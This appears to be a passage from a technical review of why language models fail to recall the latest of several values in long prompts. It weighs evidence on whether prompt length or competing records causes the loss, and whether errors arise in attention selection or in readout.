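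The results do not fit that explanation well. A model that picked one of 11 values at random for each key would have only about a 1% chance of getting all 46 wrong, so a score of zero with 10 further values points to a systematic mistake. The model may misread what "last" refers to, or the scoring may expect a different position. In the one example reported from o1, the model returned the 176th of 300 updates, which is past the middle of the stream. The positions of all 46 answers would show whether o1 makes the same mistake for every key.

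Wang and Sun's comparison of four models with their reasoning variants also gives little reason to expect a collapse. Two variants matched their base models, one did worse and one did better, although none could complete tests much beyond 100 updates.

The scores of models released after mid-2025 vary almost as widely as those of older ones. The table includes o1, from 2024, for comparison.

| Model | First-value score | Last-value score |
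|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.6 | 128.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 162.5 | 124.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 177.3 | 120.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 162.5 | 109.1 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 160.6 | 21.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 recalls far more last values than any other model, with 80% correct when each key has 100 further values and 72% when each has 300. Claude Sonnet 4, which ranks second, recalls 35% and 9%. Seven of the ten best models on this question are Claude models, but newer ones are not consistently better. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, ranks third, ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

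Chattaraj and Raj regard poor last-value recall as a constraint of the transformer architecture. Opus 4.5's results are strong evidence against this, unless its undisclosed design differs in some relevant way. A more cautious conclusion is that most models have not learned to select the latest of many values reliably, and that training or design can largely fix this at the loads the two researchers tested.

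Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, appears to be the newest model with a published score on 46-key streams. giantfish-fly lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that fail PI-LLM but gives no scores for them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026, made many errors on Guo and colleagues' logs of chained moves, but a model can make errors on that task without confusing an old value with the latest one.

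## Whether length or competition causes the loss

Adding distractors normally lengthens a prompt, so a fair test keeps the prompt's length and the target's position fixed and changes only the surrounding text. Neutral filler should then do as much harm as distractors if length causes the loss, and almost none if competition does.

The term "context rot", meaning a decline in performance as prompts grow, comes from *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval software company Chroma. Chroma hid a sentence in essays or research papers and tested 18 models at eight prompt lengths. Accuracy fell as the prompts grew, even though the question and hidden sentence stayed the same, and Chroma concluded that input size was the main cause.

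However, the surrounding text was not always neutral. One question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a subject Chroma chose because writing advice is a common theme in the essays. Adding more essays therefore also adds passages on the same topic. With essays as the surrounding text, models did better when the hidden sentence was about search methods instead, but with research papers the topic made little difference.

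Chroma also wrote four distractors, such as one about the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer prompts. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order. Neither length nor competition explains this result, because the shuffled prompt had the same length and the same sentences.

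### Neutral text and competing records at equal length

Liu uses a stricter control. Each prompt contains a target such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random position, and the model must give the river's code. The surrounding text is either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or records worded like the target, with keys drawn at random from 51 nouns. Liu tests five openly released models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

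On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with neutral filler was 0.96 to 1.00 at lengths up to 32K tokens. With competing records, accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21 at 8K to 32K tokens. Neutral filler also barely reduced accuracy for three of the other models up to 4K tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy was 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

Liu also measured the loss in log-probability of the correct code, compared with a prompt that contains only the target and the question. A loss of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. At 32K tokens, the median loss on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.004 nats with random numbers and 4.76 nats with competing records.

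Length alone cannot explain this difference, but the competing records are of two kinds. Most have other keys and are format-only distractors. Because Liu drew the keys at random, some records give the river a different code, which makes them same-key rivals. On average, a prompt has 0.8 of these same-key rivals at 512 tokens, 3.2 at 2,048 and about 50 at 32K.

In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.34 nats without a rival, depending on the model, and between 1.38 and 3.24 with at least one. Accuracy without a rival was 0.97 to 1.00, although even a 512-token prompt holds about 40 competing records. In a separate test, the number of format-only distractors, from zero to five, explained less than 0.3% of the variance in loss. This agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that thousands of records about other keys did little harm. But the result cannot be extended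 to Liu's longer prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more has at least one rival.

### Comparing the losses with an even guess

Nothing in these prompts marks the target as the correct answer, because they give no rule based on order and place the target at a random depth. Even a reader with perfect access to every record could only guess, as in Ghaffari and colleagues' test with decoy codes.

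A model that divides its probability evenly among the target and n rivals gives each code a probability of 1/(n + 1), so it has a loss of ln(n + 1) nats. The table compares this loss with those of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| Same-key rivals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from an even guess | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Measured loss | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
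| Excess | 0.68 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.47 |

An even guess accounts for roughly half of the measured loss. The other half need not come from a failure of retrieval, because any uneven guess has a higher average loss than an even one when nothing distinguishes the target. Suppose each prompt contains one rival record, a model always gives 93% of its probability to one code and 7% to the other, and the favoured code is the target in half of the prompts. The model's average loss is about 1.37 nats, the same as the measured value, although it may have read both records perfectly.

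The excess therefore shows that the model does not divide its probability evenly, but does not explain why. The model may favour early or late records. It may also give some probability to codes that belong to other keys, but this effect is probably small, because the loss without any rival was only 0.03 nats. Sorting the preferred codes by their position in the prompt would show whether order explains the excess.

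Guessing evenly among the candidate answers accounts for more of the loss in long prompts. With about 13 competing answers at 8K tokens and 50 at 32K, an even guess gives a loss of roughly 2.6 nats at 8K and 3.9 at 32K. The median losses are 2.82 and 4.76 nats.

The accuracy figures are harder to explain. A random choice would be right about 8% of the time at 8K tokens and 2% at 32K, and no reader could do better if the target were interchangeable with its rivals. Yet the models' accuracy was at least 11%. The target may appear at the start or end of the prompt more often than a given rival does, or the scoring may be more lenient than an exact match. Liu does not define accuracy precisely enough to tell.

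Liu's results are good evidence that neutral filler does little harm to simple lookups in small models, but the large losses in those results mostly reflect ambiguous questions. Guo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their single-variable test by asking for the current value. They also kept prompt length fixed, and accuracy still fell when old values replaced unrelated lines, which is better evidence that competition can make a model miss a correct answer.

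### Target attention as a predictor of the loss

Liu also tested whether attention predicts the loss in individual trials. For each model and setting, Liu used the eight heads that put the most weight on the target in the short prompt. Target attention is the weight these heads give the target's tokens from the last token of the question, averaged over the heads. It was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short prompts, depending on the model, and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing records.

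Across 126,473 trials at 512 to 2,048 tokens, Liu fitted the loss as a linear function of the logarithm of 1/(target attention). This explained 35% to 58% of the variance, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of prompt length. In prompts of 8K to 32K tokens, attention explained 32% of the variance for Qwen2.5-1.5B and length explained 2%. Length varied only fourfold in each analysis, which limits how much it could explain, but its contribution is still very small.

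The fitted lines have slopes from 1.40 to 3.97, all steeper than the slope of 1 expected if the probability of the correct code were proportional to target attention. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the slope is 2.22, halving target attention divides the probability by about 4.7. The straight line is only an approximation, because the loss on this model stays near zero until target attention falls to about 0.35, then rises steeply.

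Liu interprets the threshold to mean that the model can tolerate a moderate loss of attention before it fails. But 0.35 is about half the attention the target receives in a short prompt, which is also roughly what the target would keep if it split that attention evenly with one rival. The threshold may simply separate prompts with one valid answer from prompts with several.

The conflict-free prompts, where the question has only one right answer, support this reading. Attention explained 2% to 10% of the variance among them, though their losses are small, so there is little variance to explain. Most of the overall correlation comes from differences between prompts with and without rivals, or with different numbers of them. Adding the number of rivals to a model that already includes target attention raises R² by at most 0.04. This is consistent with rivals causing losses by drawing attention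 away from the target, but Liu did not change the attention weights to see whether the answers changed.

### Misleading passages in question answering

Gao and colleagues varied the share of misleading passages in a prompt without changing the prompt's length. They used four sets of general-knowledge questions with one correct answer each, and gave the model a passage containing the answer, surrounded by other passages of about 100 to 150 tokens. The misleading passages were ones that a keyword search had ranked highly for the question, and GPT-4o-mini removed any that contained the answer. The other surrounding passages were either repeated filler sentences or random Wikipedia passages.

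The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at 128K tokens. Repeated filler makes up the rest of each prompt, and the passage counts are estimated from the average passage length.

| Share of misleading passages | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
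| Accuracy | 87.0% | 85.5% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 70.5% | 66.0% | 62.0% |

The first 10% of misleading passages causes 58% of the total loss, which Gao and colleagues compare to the first drop of ink in clear water. In a prompt this long, 10% is about 100 passages. Accuracy falls by 13 points between 10 and 100 misleading passages and by 10.5 points between 100 and 1,000, so the decline is fairly even on a logarithmic axis. It looks concentrated at the start mainly because the share of passages is a linear scale.

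The steep start also fits the attention margins that Gao and colleagues measured in the same model. The gap between misleading passages and filler was widest, at 8.0 points, when 1% of the passages were misleading, and fell to 4.1 points when 90% were. At the average gap of 5.83 points, if 10% of the passages are misleading, they receive about 97% of the attention weight that goes to distractors.

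By the same calculation, target attention should fall roughly thirtyfold when the first 10% replaces filler, but accuracy fell by only a sixth. The model can evidently still answer many questions when the target receives very little attention, so the margins explain the direction and shape of the decline better than its size.

These experiments also show what length costs with and without misleading passages. The next table gives accuracy on Natural Questions for three models.

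| Model | Filler only, 4K | Filler only, 128K | Misleading only, 4K | Misleading only, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.0% | 55.5% | 57.5% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B loses only 2 points when filler makes its prompt 32 times longer, but the other two models lose 16.5 and 20.5 points. Length alone can therefore cause a substantial loss, even when the added text is one repeated sentence. The loss is larger still when the added passages are misleading, as expected, because longer prompts then also contain more competitors.

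We can separate the effects of length and competition by comparing prompts of different lengths with similar numbers of misleading passages. A 128K-token prompt in which 20% of the passages are misleading has slightly fewer of them than a 32K-token prompt in which every passage except the target is misleading. Averaged over the four sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5% on the longer prompts and 76.3% on the shorter ones when the additional text was filler, and 64.5% and 75.8% when it was random Wikipedia passages. Adding around 100,000 tokens therefore lowered the score by about 7 points with filler and 11 with Wikipedia passages, without any increase in the number of misleading passages.

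Gao and colleagues go further and conclude that filtering helps mainly because it shortens the prompt. In their tests, they started with 131K tokens and removed either misleading passages or random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both cases until the prompts had shrunk to 47K tokens. Removing only random passages leaves the number of misleading ones unchanged, so this is fair evidence that the rest of the text matters too.

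Another test shortened the prompts by removing both kinds of passage in proportion, keeping the misleading share at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy improved as the prompts shrank. The paper claims that this isolates length, but the test also reduces competition. Competition in softmax depends on the number of competitors, and half of a 27K prompt contains far fewer misleading passages than half of a 131K prompt.

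*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in much shorter prompts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages and a language model answers from them. Each prompt had 20 excerpts of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the hard condition, the other 19 were the top results of a keyword search. In the control, the researchers replaced 15 of those with real passages that ranked much lower. They removed every distractor that contained the answer.

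| Exact answers | Target only | 19 hard distractors | 4 hard and 15 weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

With the weaker passages, Phi-2 recovered 6 points (95% interval 1.0 to 11.0) and Qwen recovered 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5). On a more lenient measure, whether the output contained the answer anywhere, the gains were 7 and 9 points, and both intervals excluded zero. These results support the idea that competition reduces accuracy even at equal length, but Phi-2 recovered only about a fifth of the exact answers it had lost. The remaining loss could come from the added text, the four hard distractors that stayed in the prompt, or competition from the weaker passages. A condition with neutral filler would help separate these causes.

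With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's exact-answer score did not recover at all, but the 19 hard distractors had lowered it by only 1.5 points, from 31.0% to 29.5%. Repantis and colleagues rightly attribute the size of the effect to the whole set-up, including the excerpts, rather than to the model alone.

How a text is divided can also matter. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) kept prompt length and the position of the relevant information constant while increasing the number of documents. Performance fell by up to 20% in most models but was stable in Qwen2.5.

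### The case that length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that long prompts impair models even when no text competes with the target. They tested models on problems in school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and on a simple task of summing three of 50 listed variables. Each prompt gave the information needed for the problem first, then filler, then the question.

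To check retrieval, they asked the model in a separate run to recite the problem word for word. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. This shows that the information was still accessible, but not that attention reached the right parts while the model was solving the problem. Recitation is an easier kind of lookup because each copied word helps the model locate the next, whereas a sum requires it to find several separate values.

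In one experiment, they blocked attention to every filler token, so the model could attend only to the problem and the question, but they kept the position numbers as if the filler were visible. A question after 30,000 hidden tokens was still 30,000 positions away from the problem. Hidden tokens receive no attention, so competition from the filler could not explain any loss.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
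|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variables | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Liu reproduced the effect on general-knowledge questions with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu also tested retrieval with the same neutral filler both masked and visible, a comparison Du and colleagues had not made. At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 with visible filler and 0.48 to 0.54 with masked filler. If prompt length caused the loss, visible filler should have lowered scores at least as much as masked filler.

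Liu's explanation is that masking creates a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. This is convincing for retrieval, where masking clearly measures something other than the effect of ordinary text, but less certain for reasoning, because Liu tested general-knowledge questions with visible filler only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text and 53.9% with the text masked.

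Du and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not use masking. They filled the start of the prompt with whitespace and placed the problem directly before the question, so the distance between them did not grow. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral at 30,000 tokens. But whitespace can itself impair a model. In Liu's test, 4,096 tokens of it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1% to 36.0%, far more than neutral text did. Thousands of consecutive spaces may be as rare in a model's training data as a gap in the position numbers.

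Their results with ordinary essays avoid both problems, because the essays are visible, natural text and are unlikely to contain rival versions of a mathematics problem. Mistral solved 70.6% of the school mathematics problems without filler, 49.3% with 3,750 tokens of essays and 35.5% with 26,250. When the model first recited the problem and then solved it in a fresh, short prompt, it scored 66.7% at the longest length. Most of the loss therefore came from having the long text present while solving the problem, not from failing to find the problem in it.

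The proprietary models were more robust. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on the sum of variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained about 6 points on school mathematics. The figures for Claude are unreliable because its rows for the sum of variables and programming are identical.

### Why reasoning may suffer more than lookup

Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that irrelevant text does more harm when a question requires several steps. When repeated filler extended the prompt from 4K to 128K tokens, Llama 3.1 8B lost between 1 and 4 points on the three single-fact question sets and 16.5 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

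The loss on HotpotQA may not be an effect of length itself. Very large amounts of filler take some attention from the target even when each token scores low, and a question that depends on two lookups has two chances to fail. But if the lookups were independent and each failed as rarely as in the single-fact questions, the loss would have been about twice the single-fact loss, or at most about 8 points. The actual loss was larger, which suggests that models have some difficulty combining the facts or finding a second fact that the question does not name.

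The effect of neutral filler on reasoning also differs between models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested the same kind of problem in the middle and at the end of a prompt. With 8K tokens of neutral filler, position changed accuracy by at most 4 points in each of the five models initially compared. At 64K, three still showed almost no difference, but a Qwen model scored 30 points lower when the problem was in the middle.

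The content of the filler mattered much more. One type of competing filler at 64K lowered scores by 22 to 94 points across the five models. Of the wrong answers to problems in the middle, 76% matched the answer to a filler question, compared with 22% for problems at the end. The lower rate at the end suggests that chance does not explain all the matches in the middle, so competition between answers can be a problem in reasoning tasks too.

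Irrelevant text sometimes lowers accuracy even when it contains no competing answer. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded multiple-choice questions to a total of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens without changing the answer options. The added length did not generally hurt accuracy, but English padding greatly reduced some models' accuracy when there were 100 options. The same amount of irrelevant text can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on the model and the task.

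Length might also change how much a model reasons before it answers. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote shorter chains of reasoning for the same mathematics problems when the prompt contained irrelevant text. In the examples the researchers inspected, Qwen3-32B briefly dismissed the extra text and showed no sign of misunderstanding the problem. If the shorter reasoning leaves out necessary steps or checks, accuracy could fall even when the model has found the right information and the prompt contains no rival answer.

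## Where in the network the wrong value wins

Liu's correlation between target attention and loss does not show whether misplaced attention causes the wrong answers. If a model returns "Pollock" instead of "seascape", its lookup heads may have attended to the "Pollock" record (a selection error), or to the "seascape" record while other content corrupted the answer (a readout error).

A readout error can occur even when the target has more weight than any competitor. Suppose a head puts 40% of its weight on "seascape" and 20% on each of Braque, Pollock and Basquiat. The three old values are all painters, so their value vectors may resemble one another. Suppose also that all four vectors have length one, that the vectors for any two painters have a dot product of 0.6, and that each painter's vector has a dot product of 0 with the vector for "seascape". The mixture then scores 0.44 on each painter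 and 0.40 on "seascape", so the model returns a painter.

The two explanations predict different results when a researcher examines or changes the network during a wrong answer:

| Test | Selection error | Readout error |
|---|---|---|
| Measure where the lookup heads attend | Mostly the wrong record | Mostly the target |
| Make the distractors' key vectors stop matching the query | Corrects the answer | Has little effect |
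| Erase the distractors' content but keep attention fixed | Removes the wrong value without supplying the right one | Corrects the answer |

These are the pure cases. The example with the painters is a mixed case, and either change would correct it.

### Competition between matching keys

Cheng and colleagues deliberately produced selection errors in a network with 150,592 parameters and four attention layers. The network first learned a literal lookup, in which the prompt paired adjectives with labels and the network returned the label of the adjective in the query.

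They then froze everything except the input vectors of 16 adjectives and trained those on a looser task. The query was now a word not in the prompt, such as "pleasant", and the correct label was that of a word in the same category, such as "wonderful". Accuracy rose from 36.1% to 100%.

Copying activations from the adapted network into the original one showed where the change was. Copying the query vectors gave 62.0% accuracy, copying the key vectors at the labels gave 50.6%, and copying both gave 100%. Copying the value vectors left accuracy at 36.1%. The new ability therefore lay in the match between query and key vectors, and the rest of the lookup circuit worked as before.

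Looser matching also reduced the network's accuracy on the original task from 100% to 87.4%. Cheng and colleagues studied this drop in a second set of networks, which learned to recall colours paired with adjectives and then went through the same adaptation. The prompt now contained the exact query word, and its colour was the correct answer. The distractors were words from the same category paired with a different colour.

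| Conflicting distractors | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length in tokens | 17 | 29 | 53 | 101 |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 55.7% | 35.0% | 20.8% |
| Softmax formula with one margin | 81.4% | 59.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |

The last row is not from the paper. It uses the formula for target attention with n equal competitors, 1/(1 + n · exp(−D)), with the margin D set to about 1.5 to match the first measured accuracy. The other three values are within four points of the measured accuracy. The agreement could be partly luck, because accuracy varied between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 14 points.

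Length had almost no effect on accuracy. With one conflicting distractor and 14 from other categories, accuracy was 79.8% at 101 tokens, compared with 81.4% at 17 tokens. Accuracy stayed at 100% when all the distractors came from other categories, or when they shared the target's colour.

In the table, all the conflicting distractors have the same wrong colour, so their weights add together. If the errors come from many small weights adding up, giving each distractor its own colour should remove most of them. With three distractors, this change raised accuracy only from 55.7% to 61.2%, so it is more likely that a single distractor outscored the target in many of the prompts.

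The decisive test swapped vectors between two versions of the 101-token prompt, one with distractors from the target's category and one with distractors from other categories.

| Distractors in the prompt | Vectors taken from the other version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | None | 20.8% |
| Same category | Distractors' key vectors | 100% |
| Same category | Distractors' value vectors | 21.0% |
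| Other categories | Distractors' key vectors | 21.1% |
| Other categories | Distractors' value vectors | 100% |

Changing the key vectors was enough to remove or create the failure, which is strong causal evidence for selection errors in this network. Exchanging the value vectors is less informative because both prompts' value vectors seem to contain the same colours, so the exchange changed little of what the heads could copy. When the harmless prompt received the conflicting prompt's key vectors, the network gave the shared wrong colour in 78.5% of cases, so that colour must already have been in the harmless prompt's value vectors.

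The harmless prompt is better evidence against readout errors here, because its distractors held the wrong colour and the network still made no mistakes as long as their keys didn't match the query.

It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary language models. During adaptation, all words of one category had the same answer within a prompt, so the network could answer correctly without distinguishing them. The experiment shows how matching keys can cause errors, but not how often they do in a model trained on ordinary text.

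### How earlier text breaks a tie

When two records have the same word before the value, text further back can still distinguish them. Cheng and colleagues tested this with prompts of four records that combined two people with two categories of word. The person's name came two, three or four tokens before the value. The researchers built the key vectors with a single local layer and set how many tokens back it reached.

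Accuracy was 100% when the name lay within this range and 49% to 50% when it did not. A short proof shows why accuracy can't exceed 50% in the second case. If the names lie outside the local layer's range, swapping them leaves every key vector, value vector and query unchanged, so the network gives the same answer to both prompts. But the swap changes the correct answer, so the network can be right on at most one of the two.

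Blocking the path from the name to the value's position also reduced accuracy to about 50%, and most of the wrong answers came from the other record in the right category. Restoring only the target's original key vector brought accuracy back to 100%, but restoring its value vector did not help. Blocking the path from the word directly before the value mostly produced answers from the wrong category.

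These results divide target attention into two factors:

target attention = attention on all candidates × share of that attention on the target

In the "visual art" prompt, the candidates are the four values of that key. If a head puts 90% of its attention on them, and a quarter of that goes to "seascape", target attention is 22.5%. In another small network, Cheng and colleagues swapped only the earlier context. Total attention on the candidates stayed the same, but the preference between them reversed. The network first learned to concentrate attention on the candidates, and only later to prefer the right one.

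Wrong answers in update tests are mostly old values of the queried key, which suggests that models find that key's values and then select the wrong one. But the answers alone can't establish this for Wang and Sun's test, because its keys are categories. A model asked about visual art could exclude "hook remover" by its meaning, even if much of its attention went to records about tools.

The proof about swapped names also applies to updates. If the key vectors contain no information about order, swapping "Pollock" and "seascape" leaves the lookup head's output unchanged, even though the correct answer changes.

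### Errors with attention on the target

The main evidence for readout errors comes from *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026), which uses the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. The model reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of "k t r t" is a match, but the last letter of "t k r t" is not, because the earlier "t" is three positions back. A repeated letter like this, at a nearby but wrong distance, is called a lure.

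Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Sensitivity (d′) was measured as the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, with zero meaning chance performance. Median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. At N = 2, the models accepted a median of 79% of lures one position away from the target, but only 4% of other non-matches.

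Gong then examined misses, the true matches that a model rejected. For each model, Gong selected the five attention heads that mattered most for the task and compared their attention to the target's line with that to the lines directly before and after it. A neighbouring line received more attention than the target's line on a median of 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In most of the remaining misses, either the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer or later layers lost the right one.

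This is weaker evidence for readout errors than it may seem, for three reasons:

- The target only had to receive at least as much attention as either neighbour. A head that gave it 10% of its weight and each neighbour 5% would pass.
- On a true match, the target is the letter that equals the query, so a head that ignores position and looks for identical letters would pass almost every time. The test can't tell whether attention distinguishes between equal matches.
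- The largest model is an exception. In Qwen2.5-14B, a neighbouring line received more attention on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. The five heads may not carry much of the task in this model, because disabling its ten most important heads did relatively little harm.

Accepted lures more closely resemble superseded values, because the matching content is in the wrong place. In 91% to 96% of these errors, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target.

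Gong still attributes these errors to readout, because the models had computed the information needed to avoid them. A linear classifier trained on the residual stream separated matches from lures almost perfectly at N = 2 and N = 3, while the models' own answers did so only slightly better than chance. The classifier also correctly identified a median of 95% (N = 2) and 86% (N = 3) of the lures that the models had accepted as matches. These results show that the residual stream contained information about distance, but not that it was in a form the later layers could use.

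### What Gong's interventions changed

Gong also changed the networks' activations and measured the effect on sensitivity for N = 2 to 4:

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
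| Remove half of the letter identity from every earlier line except the target's | +0.60 |
| Remove a random component of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter identity from the target's line | −1.54 |

Removing the other letters' identity improved results for 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 3, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 1.60 to 3.38. The method requires knowing which line is the target, so it can test a cause but is not a practical remedy.

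A simple formula shows why removing other letters' content could help so much. Gong treats the decision as the sum of a signal from the target, content from the other letters, and noise. If an intervention removes a fraction α of the other letters' content, then

d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

S is the separation that the signal creates between matches and non-matches, and β is the shift that the other letters cause, which is negative when lures resemble matches. σ_D² is the variance from the other letters, and σ_z² is the variance from noise. With S = 3, β = −1 and both variances equal to 1, d′ is 1.41. Removing half of the other letters' content raises d′ to 2.24.

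Sharpening one head would do much less, because other heads can also carry the content. The formula predicts that removing all of the content works best, but in the experiment this gave a smaller median gain (+0.46) than removing half, so the formula is incomplete.

The interventions do not separate readout errors from selection errors. Gong removed letter identity from the residual stream at every layer, and heads compute both keys and values from that stream. A lure with half its identity missing probably matches the query less well and receives less attention. False alarms fell from 23% to 9% while correct detections barely changed, as we would expect if lures received less attention.

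The small effect of sharpening does not rule out selection errors either. Sharpening multiplies every difference between attention scores, so if a lure outscores the target, sharpening widens the gap. This result is good evidence against one explanation, that attention favours the target but is too spread out.

Gong builds on *In-context superposition* by Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026). According to Gong, they found that errors on the N-back task lean towards recent letters. They also found that the models' internal representations of different letters overlap, so reading one item also picks up part of another, as with the three painters. Suppressing directions that encode letter identity sometimes improved performance. When Gong repeated this with a single direction, the median gain was only 0.11, so the overlap seems to involve many directions.

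Attention in this task also differs greatly between model families. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports that better models generally attend more to the item they must retrieve. Its measure of this attention peaked at 39% and 72% in two Qwen models but stayed below 10% in both Llama models. The researchers could not explain the difference. A fixed threshold for "attention on the target" could therefore classify errors differently in different families.

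### Small transformers trained on the N-back task

Gong also trained small transformers from scratch. In those with one attention layer and no residual stream, sensitivity declined slightly with N, from a d′ of 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. Such a network can't compare two letters after reading them, because their weighted average doesn't show whether they are equal. It can detect a match only through a change in where attention goes. When Gong forced attention to split between the current letter and the target, both letters reached the output, but sensitivity fell to nearly zero.

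With learned position codes, adding a second layer and a residual stream raised d′ to between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. The first layer can copy the letter from N positions back, and the second can compare it with the current letter. Pretrained models have more than enough layers to do the same, so the transformer architecture does not make their decline in performance as N grows unavoidable.

Attention in the one-layer networks can also separate two equal matches by position alone. A letter at the correct distance scored 3.6 to 6.7 points higher than an identical letter one position away, depending on N. Even at the smallest margin, the wrong letter gets less than 3% of the target's attention weight.

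### Finding the latest of several equal matches

The latest value of a key is easier to define by position than the letter N places back, because it is the nearest match. ALiBi, a position encoding, lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, so a head that uses it always favours the most recent of several equal matches. This preference made Gong's two-layer ALiBi models fail the N-back task when N was above 1, but an update question requires the same preference.

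A steady preference of this kind would also limit the damage from further updates. Suppose each value of a key scores b points higher than the value before it. Relative to the latest value, the old values have weights of exp(−b), exp(−2b) and so on, which always total less than 1/(exp(b) − 1). With b = 3, the latest value keeps at least 95% of the weight on its key, however many updates came before. With b = 1 it keeps at least 63%, and with b = 0.1 at least 9.5%.

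Wang and Sun found no such levelling off at a useful accuracy. One possible reason is that models' preference for recent text weakens with distance. If the penalty grows with the logarithm of distance, for example, and the values are evenly spaced, the second-latest value could have half the weight of the latest, the third-latest a third, and so on. The latest would then have 48% of the total weight with 4 values, 23% with 40 and 15% with 400. These figures illustrate the difference between the two penalties and were not measured in a model.

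A large b also favours later records about other keys. In Wang and Sun's streams, the target is on average about as far from the end of the stream as it is from the key's previous value. If b is 3, a record at the end has a recency advantage of roughly 3 points over the target, so the target's advantage from matching the key must be well above 3 for the target to win.

Attention can learn to find the latest value without help from a recurrent layer. Cheng and colleagues trained a small network with only local and global attention. After 1,500 steps, it correctly answered 93.5% of questions about overwritten values and all questions about values that never changed.

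Pretrained models also use other information to connect related items, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. One of their prompts lists four pairs: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. If the question is what Tim loves, a model could find "tea" in three ways:

- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink or food from that place.
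- The lexical mechanism looks for the item that belongs with the name "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already set.

To separate these mechanisms, the researchers used another prompt that asks about Ann, who is in second place and loves pie. They took the residual stream at that prompt's last token and inserted it into the run about Tim just before the model retrieved its answer. The answer should be "jam" if the model uses position, because Joe's pair is second in the original list. It should be "ale" if the model uses Ann's name, and "pie" if it follows the pointer.

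In a list of 20 groups of items, position alone determined Gemma 2 2B's answers at the beginning and end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from groups near the indicated place. A formula combining all three mechanisms reproduced the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

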